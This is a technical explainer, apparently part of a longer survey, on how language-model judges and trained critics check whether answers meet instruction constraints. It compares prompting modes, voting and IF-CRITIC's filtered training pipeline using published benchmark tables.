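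The generated checklist failed largely because a report had to pass every check. On a related set of reports, allowing one failure raised the share of correct reports that passed from 5.6 to 69.4 percent using the same verdicts, so about 64 percent of the correct reports had failed exactly one check. A checklist reward would handle this better, since one failed check would lower it by only that item's share. IF-CRITIC's generator is also less likely to set unreasonable standards, because it copies requirements from the instruction.

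### Checking items or comparing whole answers

A judge can also rank answers without a checklist. For IF-RewardBench, Wen and colleagues showed nine general models every pair of answers to an instruction and asked which answer followed it better. They then ranked the answers by Elo score, a rating system used in chess. They shuffled the order of the answers and told the models to ignore order and length.

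The table gives the Kendall correlation with the human ranking for six of the judges. In each cell, the first number is with a checklist and the second is without one.

| Judge | All instructions | Single requests | Conversations | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.572 / 0.513 | 0.561 / 0.589 | 0.599 / 0.460 | 0.555 / 0.489 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.519 / 0.456 | 0.523 / 0.521 | 0.510 / 0.438 | 0.523 / 0.410 |
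| GLM-4.6 | 0.422 / 0.270 | 0.429 / 0.359 | 0.428 / 0.263 | 0.409 / 0.189 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.395 / 0.288 | 0.359 / 0.397 | 0.412 / 0.257 | 0.415 / 0.208 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.356 / 0.178 | 0.335 / 0.280 | 0.301 / 0.146 | 0.433 / 0.107 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.238 / 0.054 | 0.202 / 0.098 | 0.214 / 0.127 | 0.296 / −0.062 |

All nine judges did better overall with a checklist. The stronger ones gained mostly on conversations and system prompts. On single requests, Gemini-3-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked answers better without a checklist, and GPT-5-mini did equally well with or without one. In a conversation, a judge without a checklist has to work out which earlier requirements still apply, while a judge with one has them already listed.

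Conflicts between a system prompt and a user's message explain much of the remaining gap. About a fifth of the instructions with system prompts come from a benchmark where such conflicts are common. Without a checklist, most judges wrongly prefer the answer that obeys the user, and GLM-4.6's correlation on these cases is −0.568. Excluding these cases would raise its score on system prompts from 0.189 to about 0.38, close to the 0.409 it reaches with a checklist. The comparison is rough because the 0.409 still includes the conflict cases.

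The test also favours the checklist in one respect, because the judge receives the same hand-corrected list that the reference ranking is based on. An automatically generated checklist would probably help somewhat less.

The result changed when judges picked the best of eight answers. For eight of the 12 models, the answers chosen without a checklist met more constraints than those chosen with one. GPT-5-mini's choices met 85.7 percent of constraints without a checklist and 83.8 percent with one, and GLM-4.6's met 83.7 and 81.7 percent. Ties are a likely reason. A judge that overlooks faults gives several answers the top checklist score, and Wen and colleagues then averaged the quality of the tied answers. Comparing answers directly can separate them even when their checklist scores are equal.

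### One call for the whole checklist or one per item

Studies disagree about whether a judge should check all the items in one call. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, found item-by-item prompting clearly more reliable. They tested two judges with and without a short written rationale before each verdict, and measured balanced accuracy:

| Prompt | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
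| Whole checklist, verdict only | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| Whole checklist, rationale first | 70.4% | 69.9% |
| Item by item, verdict only | 75.5% | 69.0% |
| Item by item, rationale first | 82.2% | 77.4% |

The better prompts also brought different judges' scores closer together. Three judges scored the same set of answers from one model. Their estimates of the share of constraints met ranged from 55 to 80 percent when the prompt presented the whole checklist at once and asked for no rationale, and from 62 to 74 percent when it presented each item separately and asked for a rationale.

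RubricEval's 3,486 test items are a selected sample, however. Pan and colleagues started with about 20,700 checklist items from six existing benchmarks, all written or checked by people, and collected answers from nine open models. They then chose and labelled the test items in three steps:

1. Four judges (DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) checked each whole checklist in one call. The researchers discarded every item on which all four agreed.
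2. The same judges checked the remaining items one at a time. Where they now agreed, their verdict became the label, which produced 2,034 "easy" items.
3. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the judges' rationales for the rest. Where both reached the same verdict, it became the label, which produced 1,452 "hard" items. The researchers discarded the others.

In a random sample of 160 items, people agreed with 85 percent of the labels.

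This procedure gives item-by-item prompting a built-in advantage. The four judges had disagreed on every test item when they saw the whole checklist, so at least one of them was wrong on each item, and their average accuracy with the whole checklist could not exceed 75 percent. On the easy items, the label is the verdict that all four judges gave when asked item by item, so their accuracy with item-by-item prompting was 100 percent by definition.

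GPT-4.1 was one of the four judges used for the labelling, so on easy items the later test partly measured whether it would repeat its earlier answers. With rationales, it scored 95.7 percent on these items when asked about them one by one and 79.8 percent when given whole checklists. The advantage of item-by-item prompting fell from 16.0 points on easy items to 4.2 on hard ones, where the four judges had disagreed in both modes. For Qwen2.5-32B, which took no part in the labelling, the advantage was 10.8 points on easy items and 5.2 on hard ones. Item-by-item prompting therefore still helps these two judges, but by less than the headline figures suggest. On hard items about system prompts, both judges did better with the whole checklist.

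For IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues compared item-by-item judging with whole-checklist judging on 5,335 constraints that were not selected for being disputed. People labelled three of the four test sets, and programs labelled the fourth. Each cell in the table gives the item-by-item result first and the whole-checklist result second. Average F1 is the mean of positive and negative F1 across all four sets. The last two columns are estimates of the judge's behaviour on EvalCritic, a human-labelled set in which 29 percent of constraints are broken. These estimates assume that the published F1 scores were calculated from all the verdicts in the set pooled together.

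| Judge | Average F1 | Met items passed | Broken items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro (reasoning) | 0.857 / 0.855 | 86% / 92% | 79% / 71% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 0.832 / 0.849 | 89% / 94% | 71% / 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.796 / 0.815 | 84% / 92% | 72% / 67% |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 0.792 / 0.801 | 83% / 95% | 72% / 56% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.794 / 0.771 | 95% / 98% | 49% / 41% |
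| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.736 / 0.712 | 97% / 99% | 34% / 25% |
| GLM-4-32B | 0.694 / 0.677 | 98% / 98% | 31% / 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.668 / 0.641 | 98% / 99% | 23% / 17% |

Three of the four reasoning models did better when given the whole checklist at once, and the fourth, Gemini-3-Pro, did almost equally well both ways. The other four models all did better when given one item at a time. Wen and colleagues suggest that checking several constraints at once is harder, but that long reasoning lets a model use the checklist to see how the constraints relate.

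Both studies therefore find that judges without long reasoning, including GPT-4.1, are more accurate when they check one item at a time. The studies differ mainly in the size of the effect. GPT-4.1's estimated balanced accuracy is about 3 to 5 points higher item by item on the three human-labelled sets in the IF-CRITIC study, compared with nearly 12 points in RubricEval. Pan and colleagues did not test any reasoning models in both modes, so their result does not contradict the finding that such models can handle a whole checklist.

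The last two columns suggest another reason for the split. On EvalCritic, whole-checklist prompting made every judge more lenient, although GLM-4-32B's treatment of met items barely changed. Judges without long reasoning already passed nearly all the met items, so being more lenient mostly made them miss more faults. The reasoning models had been failing many met items, and showing them the whole checklist removed a good share of these false alarms. Most judges also became more lenient on the other two human-labelled sets, although o4-mini became stricter on one of them.

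Which mode looks better also depends on the measure. For QwQ-32B on EvalCritic, whole-checklist prompting raises average F1 from 0.766 to 0.778 but lowers estimated balanced accuracy from 78 to 75 percent. Balanced accuracy gives broken items half the weight even when they are rare, while F1 is more sensitive to false alarms on met items, which far outnumber broken ones.

To see which mode makes the better reward, suppose again that a perfect answer competes with one that breaks one of five constraints, and that errors are independent. The estimated rates give these outcomes:

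| Judge and prompt | Perfect answer scores higher | Tie | Perfect answer scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, item by item | 53% | 29% | 18% |
| QwQ-32B, whole checklist | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| GPT-4.1, item by item | 47% | 43% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1, whole checklist | 41% | 53% | 6% |

Giving QwQ-32B the whole checklist at once, rather than one item at a time, halves the number of reversed rankings and barely reduces the number of correct ones. GPT-4.1 finds the better answer more often when prompted item by item, but it also reverses more pairs. A developer who uses a reasoning model as the source of reward therefore has little reason to check items separately, especially since separate calls cost more.

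Newer judges have been tested less directly. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and dialogues, using both separate checks and whole-checklist verdicts. They treat separate checks as the standard method because of the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on others. That effect could explain why whole-checklist verdicts are lenient. Their main conclusions about cheaper alternatives to these judges held in both modes.

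### Reasoning and repeated votes

Wen and colleagues also varied how much two open models reasoned and how often they voted on IF-RewardBench. For voting, they sampled several judgements from the same model and took the majority. The table gives the Kendall correlation:

| Setting | GLM-4.6, checklist | GLM-4.6, no checklist | Qwen-3-32B, checklist | Qwen-3-32B, no checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
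| One run, no reasoning | 0.284 | 0.253 | 0.253 | 0.106 |
| One run, with reasoning | 0.422 | 0.270 | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| 3 votes | 0.460 | 0.297 | 0.298 | 0.147 |
| 5 votes | 0.484 | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.165 |
| 7 votes | 0.484 | 0.304 | 0.298 | 0.163 |
| 9 votes | 0.480 | 0.293 | 0.294 | 0.158 |

Without reasoning, GLM-4.6 lost a third of its correlation and most of the benefit of the checklist. This fits the IF-CRITIC results, since the judge received the whole checklist in one call. Qwen-3-32B lost much less. Even a brief rationale added 7 to 9 points in RubricEval's tests.

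Five votes raised GLM-4.6 from 0.422 to 0.484, about a fifth of the way to the human baseline of 0.755. Further votes added nothing. With a checklist, Qwen-3-32B gained almost nothing from voting.

Voting helps when the judge is usually right about an item, but makes an error more likely when the judge is usually wrong. The following calculation compares two judges that each miss 40 percent of faults in a single run. The first has a 40 percent chance of missing each fault. The second misses a difficult third of the faults 90 percent of the time and the rest 15 percent of the time.

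| Number of votes | Faults missed when all are equally hard | Faults missed when a third are very hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 35% |
| 9 | 27% | 34% |
| No limit | 0% | 33% |

The second judge gains a little from the first few votes and then stops improving, much like GLM-4.6. A judge that consistently misreads a constraint would show this pattern, because each new run would repeat the mistake. In the IF-CRITIC study, turning off random sampling barely changed DeepSeek-R1's average F1, which was 0.815 when it always chose the most probable next token and 0.814 with its usual random sampling.

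Voting across different models removes fewer errors when the models fail on the same items, as they often do. Pan and colleagues tested their four judges on human-labelled items. When all four agreed, they were right 96.6 percent of the time. On disputed items, a majority vote was right only 69.5 percent of the time, while o3 alone reached 79.9 percent. Having two reasoning models weigh the judges' rationales, and keeping only verdicts on which both agreed, raised accuracy to 85.4 percent, which suggests that the rationales were more useful than a count of votes.

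Rao and Callison-Burch measured how often their three language models made the same errors as Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation. On the items where Jev was most confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0 percent of the time, compared with the 50.3 percent expected if the errors were independent. Larger models from the same vendors repeated these errors. Passing only the verdicts Jev was unsure about to a language model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge.

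Some of these shared errors may come from the human labels. On criteria with graded scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human raters, and most gave lower marks than the raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the written criteria. Clearer criteria might resolve such cases, but more votes would only repeat the judges' shared interpretation.

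## Building a small critic from filtered critiques, and testing each step

Better prompts and extra votes don't correct errors that a judge makes every time, and both add work to every verdict. Training a critic shifts that work to before the critic is used. For IF-CRITIC, Wen and colleagues collected several critiques of each answer from a large model and filtered them using a counting program, a vote and two other models. They then trained the critic on the filtered critiques in two stages.

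### Collecting the critiques

Wen and colleagues started with user instructions from real applications. Language models sorted the instructions into ten kinds of task and graded their clarity, and a classifier trained on a small set of human labels estimated how complex the constraints were. After balancing the categories, the researchers had 55,000 instructions. They drew two models at random from a pool of 15 to answer each instruction, which gave 110,000 answers. The pool included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, seven versions of GLM-4 and three of Qwen2.5, and these models differ widely in how well they follow instructions.

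The checklist generator supplied the constraints, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote five critiques of each answer, about 550,000 in all. For each constraint, DeepSeek-R1 had to copy it out, explain step by step whether the answer meets it, and then give a verdict. A language model writes from left to right, so an explanation can influence the verdict only if it comes first.

DeepSeek-R1 is not accurate enough for one critique per answer to suffice, though generating only one would have taken much less compute. Its published F1 scores on EvalCritic imply that it gets about 85 percent of verdicts right and misses about a third of the broken constraints. A small model trained on single critiques would also learn these errors.

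### The four filters

The filters work on one checklist item at a time, so they can remove a critique's passage on the word limit and keep the rest.

Two other models, GLM-4-Plus and Qwen2.5-72B, check every explanation and verdict. Each judges whether the explanation is correct, given the instruction and the answer. Each also judges whether the verdict follows from the explanation, seeing only the constraint and the critique. A critique that finds a small fault but still passes the item fails this second check, because the rules allow no partial credit. An objection from either model is enough to remove a critique, and this step removed 11.3 percent of the data.

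Both checkers are weaker judges than the model they check. When Wen and colleagues prompted all three item by item, average F1 was 0.796 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.738 for GLM-4-Plus and 0.668 for Qwen2.5-72B. They also measured a negative F1 of 0.251 for Qwen2.5-72B on IF-RewardBench, about a third of the human score. A weak judge may still be a useful checker, since a finished explanation shows it where to look. But a model that rarely notices faults is more likely to reject a correct "not met" than a mistaken "met", so this filter may remove some of the correct critiques of faults that the critic most needs to learn from. Wen and colleagues do not break the 11.3 percent down by verdict.

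Qwen2.5-72B decides whether a constraint concerns length and, if so, copies out the parts of the answer it applies to. A Python script measures those parts. DeepSeek-R1 then receives the measurements and writes a new critique of the item. The prompt tells it to treat the measurements as absolutely accurate and not to count for itself. The prompt leaves out the old critique, so DeepSeek-R1 judges the item afresh and can reverse its earlier verdict.

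**A majority verdict.** For each item, the most common verdict wins, and its share of the critiques is the confidence:

confidence = (critiques with the majority verdict) / N

Wen and colleagues discard the item if the confidence is below 0.75. With N = 5, four matching verdicts give 0.8 and pass, while three give 0.6 and fail. Removals by the two checkers complicate this. The published formula divides by N, so a removed critique counts against the majority. Dividing by the number of critiques still in use would give different results in some cases:

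| Critiques left | Verdicts | Share of five | Share of those left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 0.80, kept | 0.80, kept |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 0.60, discarded | 0.60, discarded |
| 4 | 4 to 0 | 0.80, kept | 1.00, kept |
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 0.60, discarded | 0.75, kept |
| 3 | 3 to 0 | 0.60, discarded | 1.00, kept |

Several explanations usually support the winning verdict, and the critic needs one to learn from. Wen and colleagues compare them in pairs with difflib, a Python library that measures how much two texts overlap, and keep the explanation with the highest average overlap. In their diagram, three explanations have pairwise overlaps of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.3, and they keep the one in both the 0.7 and 0.8 pairs. This favours the most common wording, so an explanation that cites a decisive detail the others overlooked would probably be discarded.

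### One item through the filters

The example from the first section can show the filters at work. The instruction limits each point to 12 words, and the three points have 14, 14 and 15. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 writes these five critiques of the item (the critiques are invented for illustration):

| Critique | What the explanation claims | Verdict | After the two checkers | After the program's count |
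|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14, 14 and 15 words | not met | kept | not met |
| B | 12 words in each point | met | kept | not met |
| C | 13, 13 and 14 words | not met | kept | not met |
| D | The last point is too long | met | removed | – |
| E | 11, 12 and 12 words | met | kept | not met |

The checkers remove D because its verdict contradicts its explanation. They let B and E through because the checkers count no better than DeepSeek-R1. The script then reports 14, 14 and 15, and all four remaining critiques conclude "not met". Since four of the five original critiques agree, the confidence is 0.8 and the item stays. The explanation closest in wording to the other three goes into the training data.

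Without the script, the remaining verdicts would have split two against two, and the item would have dropped out. With one more miscount among the five, the wrong verdict could have outnumbered the correct one. The filters can also interfere with each other. If the checkers had noticed B's miscount and removed that critique, only three critiques would have remained. All three would have been correct after the script's count, but the published formula would have discarded the item at 0.6.

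### Training on the critic's own mistakes

Wen and colleagues split the filtered critiques 60 to 40. They used the larger part for ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-14B, which trains the model to make each critique more probable. They used the rest for a round of DPO that trained the critic itself on pairs of critiques.

To make a pair, the fine-tuned critic writes ten critiques of the same answer. A critique can serve as the rejected one if at least one of its verdicts disagrees with the filtered data. The chosen critique is a copy of the rejected one with only the misjudged items replaced. Each replacement comes from another of the ten critiques that judged the item correctly, and the overlap measure picks the explanation if several qualify. If all ten critiques misjudged an item, the pair is dropped. Each answer contributes at most one pair, so this stage uses no more than about 44,000 pairs.

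The advantage of such pairs follows from the DPO loss, which compares the log probabilities of the two texts. The log probability of a critique is a sum over its items:

log p(critique) = log p(item 1) + log p(item 2 | item 1) + … + log p(item n | all earlier items)

Suppose the critic judges four of the five items in the example correctly but wrongly passes item 4, the word limit. The two critiques then have the same text for items 1 to 3, so those terms cancel exactly in the loss. Item 4 differs in both explanation and verdict. Item 5 has the same text in both critiques, but the text before it differs, so its terms cancel only approximately. Nearly all of the update therefore comes from item 4, which the critic misjudged.

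Two critiques sampled separately would differ in wording throughout. If each item takes 60 tokens, the pair differs in about 300 tokens, and perhaps 60 of them concern the misjudged item. Training would also reinforce whatever phrasing the critique with more correct verdicts happened to use, along with any error it makes that the other avoids.

The replacement passages come from the critic itself, so the two passages in a pair have a similar style and differ mainly in their verdict. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct passage on every item in the filtered data, and using those passages would save pairs that the method now has to drop. But DeepSeek-R1's style differs from the critic's, so the loss could fall simply because the critic learned to sound more like DeepSeek-R1.

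Each pair needs a right and a wrong verdict on the same item, so this stage mostly corrects items on which the critic wavers. If the critic judges an item correctly half the time, ten attempts almost always include both verdicts. The chance of getting both falls to about 65 percent if the critic is right 90 percent of the time, and to about 10 percent if it is right only 1 percent of the time. This stage should therefore make the critic more consistent, but it can do little about items the critic consistently misreads.

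### Removing one step at a time

Wen and colleagues tested each design choice by training a new critic without it. They used the same four test sets as in the comparison of prompting modes, drawing 150 instructions each from EvalCritic, CFBench and TRACE, and 454 from the first round of the Chinese version of Multi-IF. Two of six models answered each instruction. The scores below are the mean of positive and negative F1, and the last column gives the average loss across the four sets.

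| Version of the critic | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.895 | – |
| Raw critiques, no filters | 0.814 | 0.792 | 0.774 | 0.780 | 0.075 |
| Without checks by other models | 0.851 | 0.858 | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.011 |
| Without lengths from a program | 0.827 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.825 | 0.049 |
| Without the majority verdict | 0.840 | 0.804 | 0.821 | 0.849 | 0.036 |
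| Without selecting explanations | 0.840 | 0.846 | 0.807 | 0.858 | 0.027 |
| Training on one item at a time | 0.844 | 0.830 | 0.816 | 0.859 | 0.028 |

Filtering helps. The critic trained on raw critiques scored 0.047 to 0.115 lower, with the largest drop on Multi-IF, where programs can verify every constraint. On that set it scored 0.780, compared with 0.883 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 can work through a count in its long reasoning before it writes the critique, but the small critic learns only from the critique, which may give a number without showing how it was reached.

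Counting with a program was the most valuable filter on EvalCritic, TRACE and Multi-IF. On CFBench, which covers many types of constraint, the majority verdict mattered more (a loss of 0.059, compared with 0.040 for the program counts). The checks by two other models contributed least on every set, which is consistent with their weakness as judges.

The losses from removing the four filters one at a time add up to 0.123, well above the 0.075 lost when all four are removed together. Each filter therefore seems to work better alongside the others. The word-limit example suggests why. A vote among miscounted lengths can confirm the miscount, but if the program counts the words first, the vote confirms the right answer.

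Selecting explanations had a larger effect than one might expect, given that it never changes a verdict, perhaps because consistent wording makes the data easier for a small model to learn from. Training on whole checklists also beat training on single items. Most judges without long reasoning do better when asked about one item at a time, but a model can evidently learn to handle the whole list.

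The variants of the preference stage differ even more:

| Preference training | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only misjudged items differ, corrected with the critic's own text | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.895 |
| Only misjudged items differ, corrected with DeepSeek-R1's text | 0.828 | 0.836 | 0.801 | 0.840 |
| Pairs of whole critiques | 0.797 | 0.797 | 0.785 | 0.841 |
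| None (fine-tuning on all the data) | 0.815 | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.841 |

Compared with no preference training, DPO on whole critiques lowered scores on three sets and made no difference on the fourth. Restricting the differences to misjudged items recovered the loss on EvalCritic and CFBench, but with DeepSeek-R1's text as the correction, the critic still scored slightly lower on TRACE and Multi-IF than without preference training. Only combining the two ideas improved scores on all four sets, by an average of 0.046, which is about as much as the counting program contributes.

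Wen and colleagues do not report repeated training runs, so small differences in scores may not be reliable. Their main results imply that the full method scores 0.867 on EvalCritic and 0.861 on CFBench, but the removal experiments list 0.861 and 0.863 for what should be the same critic. The checks by other models changed the CFBench score by 0.005, which is no larger than the 0.006 discrepancy on EvalCritic. Removing the counts, the vote or the preference stage caused losses several times larger.

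### Accuracy against general judges

IF-CRITIC's average F1 over the four sets is 0.866. Gemini-3-Pro, the strongest general judge in the comparison, reached 0.857 when prompted item by item and 0.855 with the whole checklist. Each cell below gives positive F1 and then negative F1:

| Test set | IF-CRITIC | Gemini-3-Pro, item by item | Gemini-3-Pro, whole checklist | o4-mini, whole checklist | DeepSeek-R1, whole checklist |
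|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalCritic | 0.927 / 0.806 | 0.887 / 0.744 | 0.902 / 0.742 | 0.911 / 0.753 | 0.895 / 0.716 |
| CFBench | 0.937 / 0.785 | 0.934 / 0.794 | 0.945 / 0.808 | 0.935 / 0.761 | 0.928 / 0.725 |
| TRACE | 0.942 / 0.739 | 0.932 / 0.704 | 0.932 / 0.655 | 0.925 / 0.639 | 0.910 / 0.579 |
| Multi-IF | 0.945 / 0.844 | 0.962 / 0.898 | 0.960 / 0.892 | 0.964 / 0.900 | 0.938 / 0.828 |

IF-CRITIC beats DeepSeek-R1, its teacher, on every measure. It can do so because its training data combines five DeepSeek-R1 attempts with a vote and exact counts, which makes the data more accurate than a typical single attempt. On EvalCritic, the F1 scores imply that IF-CRITIC passes about 95 percent of met constraints and flags about 77 percent of broken ones, compared with 92 and 67 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

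IF-CRITIC's lead over Gemini-3-Pro is much less secure. On Multi-IF, both Gemini-3-Pro and o4-mini beat it with either prompting method. By the same kind of estimate, IF-CRITIC misses about 16 percent of the broken constraints there, roughly twice as many as either of them. Gemini-3-Pro is also better at finding faults on CFBench, and when given the whole checklist, it scores higher there on both F1 measures.

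IF-CRITIC's advantage comes partly from TRACE but mostly from EvalCritic, a set that Wen and colleagues made. DeepSeek-R1 added the constraints to EvalCritic's instructions, and Wen and colleagues' own generator wrote the checklists. The instructions come from different applications than IF-CRITIC's training data, and people supplied the correct verdicts, so the set does not simply repeat what the critic has learned. But the constraints and checklists are similar in form to those in the training data. On the other three sets, IF-CRITIC averages 0.865, the same as Gemini-3-Pro when it judges the whole checklist at once and slightly below the 0.871 that Gemini-3-Pro reaches when it judges each item separately.

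IF-CRITIC seems to match a leading general model of late 2025 on this task, with each ahead on some types of constraint. That is a strong result for a model with 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about five times larger and from the same family as IF-CRITIC's base model, averaged only 0.641 with the whole checklist.

People also compared explanations for 300 constraints, judging them first on correctness, then on how informative and helpful they were. IF-CRITIC's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 9.3 percentage points against QwQ-32B and by 7.7 against DeepSeek-R1, and its explanations were on par with o4-mini's. Many comparisons were ties because both explanations were correct.

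### How small the critic can be

The same training data gives different results with different base models:

| Base model | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.806 | 0.813 | 0.810 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.855 | 0.823 | 0.820 | 0.848 | 0.837 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.797 | 0.810 | 0.801 | 0.810 | 0.805 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (used for IF-CRITIC) | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.840 | 0.895 | 0.865 |
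| Qwen3-14B | 0.868 | 0.863 | 0.828 | 0.860 | 0.855 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.879 | 0.854 | 0.833 | 0.867 | 0.858 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that models of about 8 billion parameters cannot fully learn the task, while 14 billion parameters are enough and adding more helps very little. The average gain of 0.055 from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-14B supports their conclusion, but calling the smaller critics "insufficient" is harsh. The critic built on Qwen3-8B averages 0.837, above DeepSeek-R1's 0.815 with the whole checklist, and comes within 0.006 of IF-CRITIC on EvalCritic. It falls furthest behind IF-CRITIC on Multi-IF and CFBench.

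The slight drop at 32 billion parameters is probably weak evidence about the effect of size, because Wen and colleagues used the 14-billion-parameter model for their main experiments and may have tuned their training settings for it. Other developers accept a smaller critic to gain speed. *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter verifier trained on verdicts from Qwen3-32B. Like IF-CRITIC, it checks every item in one pass, but it weights mandatory rules and broader principles separately in its score.

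### Errors that pass through the filters

The main direct evidence about the quality of the training data is a manual check of 70 critiques containing 353 items. Wen and colleagues found 96.03 percent of the verdicts and 92.35 percent of the explanations completely correct, which leaves 14 wrong verdicts and 27 flawed explanations. Because the sample is small, the true error rate for verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from 2.4 to 6.6 percent, and the range is wider if errors cluster in particular answers. At about five items per answer, a 4 percent error rate would mean roughly 20,000 wrong verdicts in the full data.

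The kind of error matters as much as the number. About a quarter of the constraints in the four test sets are broken. If the sample has the same share, 14 errors would mean that about one broken constraint in six is marked as met, if all the errors are of that kind, or that only about one met constraint in twenty is marked as broken, if they are all of the other kind. Overall accuracy is the same in both cases, but the first would teach the critic to be lenient.

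Some of these errors probably come from having a single teacher. If each of DeepSeek-R1's verdicts had an independent 85 percent chance of being right, a vote with the 0.75 threshold would keep about 84 percent of the items, and only about 0.3 percent of the kept verdicts would be wrong. The manual check found an error rate more than ten times that, even after the other filters. This suggests that DeepSeek-R1 often repeats a mistake in all or most of its five attempts, so the mistake passes the vote with high confidence.

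DeepSeek-R1 also contributed to almost every other part of the process. It wrote the lists that the checklist generator learned from, rewrote the critiques that involved length, and was one of the 15 models whose answers it judged. If it favoured its own answers, the critic could have learned to favour them too. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that IF-CRITIC may favour certain models' answers or longer answers, and they propose a debate between several models during judging as a possible remedy. A second teacher model would address the problem earlier, since two models are less likely to share every misreading, though judges from different companies do share many.

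The vote also removes items on which DeepSeek-R1's repeated judgments differ. These are likely to include the doubtful cases, such as an answer that is only somewhat formal, so the critic gets little training on the cases where a judge needs it most.

### Length as the only measured constraint

The program measures only length. Wen and colleagues gave it this role because length constraints are common and an earlier version of IF-CRITIC struggled with them, though it handled other checkable constraints well. They list the omission of keywords and structural formats as a limitation. The weaker results on Multi-IF suggest that extending the program to these constraints could still improve the critic, although the published scores do not separate length from other constraints.

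Even for length, the count is correct only if Qwen2.5-72B extracts the right part of the answer. If it leaves out the word "First" or includes a heading, the script will count the wrong text, and DeepSeek-R1 must use that count. The example's points are over the limit with or without their opening words, but a point of 13 words including "First" would pass or fail depending on whether the extract included that word.

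Under its prompt, DeepSeek-R1 must not mention the supplied measurements and must write its explanation as though it had done the counting itself. IF-CRITIC therefore learns to state lengths confidently, but it has no program to measure them when it judges a new answer, so a reader of its critiques cannot tell a correct count from a guess. It can still learn to estimate length from the text, and the removal experiments show that it does improve.

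*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (Liu and Wang, October 2026) introduced ReVeR, whose 4-billion-parameter judge can write and run short Python programs before giving its verdicts. The judge uses them to check word and paragraph counts, required openings, banned terms, valid formats and arithmetic, and relies on reading for everything else. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, worked under the same conditions, and the training data includes the programs and their output. The judge therefore learns how to obtain a count, unlike IF-CRITIC, which is trained on the resulting number.

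Liu and Wang also filter their data against known preferences. They had the teacher score both answers in each of 41,388 pairs separately, without seeing which was preferred, and kept the 73.2 percent of pairs in which the preferred answer scored higher. Unlike a vote among one model's critiques, this test can catch a mistake that the teacher makes every time. It is also coarser, because the teacher can rank a pair correctly even when some of its verdicts are wrong.

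Liu and Wang report that ReVeR chooses the preferred answer more accurately on average than 8-billion-parameter models that apply rubrics to pairs of answers, and that its lead is clearest on instruction following. They did not compare it with IF-CRITIC, but their result suggests that the minimum size Wen and colleagues found applies to critics that have to count by reading, and that a smaller model may be enough if it can run code.

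### A pairwise test without the ties

IF-CRITIC's most impressive figures come from a comparison with four models that specialise in evaluating answers. Wen and colleagues selected pairs in which one answer meets every constraint and the other does not, and measured how often each model preferred the right one:

| Model | EvalCritic | CFBench | TRACE | Multi-IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-CRITIC | 96.4% | 95.6% | 88.2% | 97.7% |
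| RM-R1 (32B) | 60.7% | 71.1% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| RRM-32B | 53.4% | 68.9% | 76.5% | 63.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (8B) | 57.1% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 70.5% |
| Prometheus-BGB (8x7B) | 46.4% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 48.9% |

Before calculating these rates, the IF-CRITIC paper removed every pair to which IF-CRITIC gave equal scores, "to ensure a fair comparison". The other models have to choose one answer, so ties are hard to compare. But a tie in this test is usually a failure, because one answer is better. The most common cause would be a fault that IF-CRITIC overlooked, and removing the pair leaves that error out of the rates.

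Wen and colleagues do not report how many pairs they removed, but IF-CRITIC's estimated error rates on EvalCritic give an idea. The calculation assumes five constraints and independent errors:

| Constraints that the worse answer breaks | Better answer scores higher | Tie | Worse answer scores higher | Success rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 28% | 6% | 92% |
| 2 | 87% | 11% | 2% | 98% |

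The published 96.4 percent lies between the two success rates in the last column. If ties counted as errors, IF-CRITIC's result on EvalCritic would probably fall to between 66 and 87 percent. That is still above the other four models' published rates, but the margin is smaller, and it is less certain because their rates might also change on the full set of pairs.

Liu and Wang count ties as errors, but their scoring makes ties rare. ReVeR gives an answer one point for each mandatory rule it meets. It also scores broader qualities from 0 to 100, then scales those scores so that they add less than one point in total. An answer that meets more rules therefore always wins, and the quality scores only break ties between answers that meet the same number. IF-CRITIC's reward has no such tiebreaker.

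## Training runs that compare small critics with large judges

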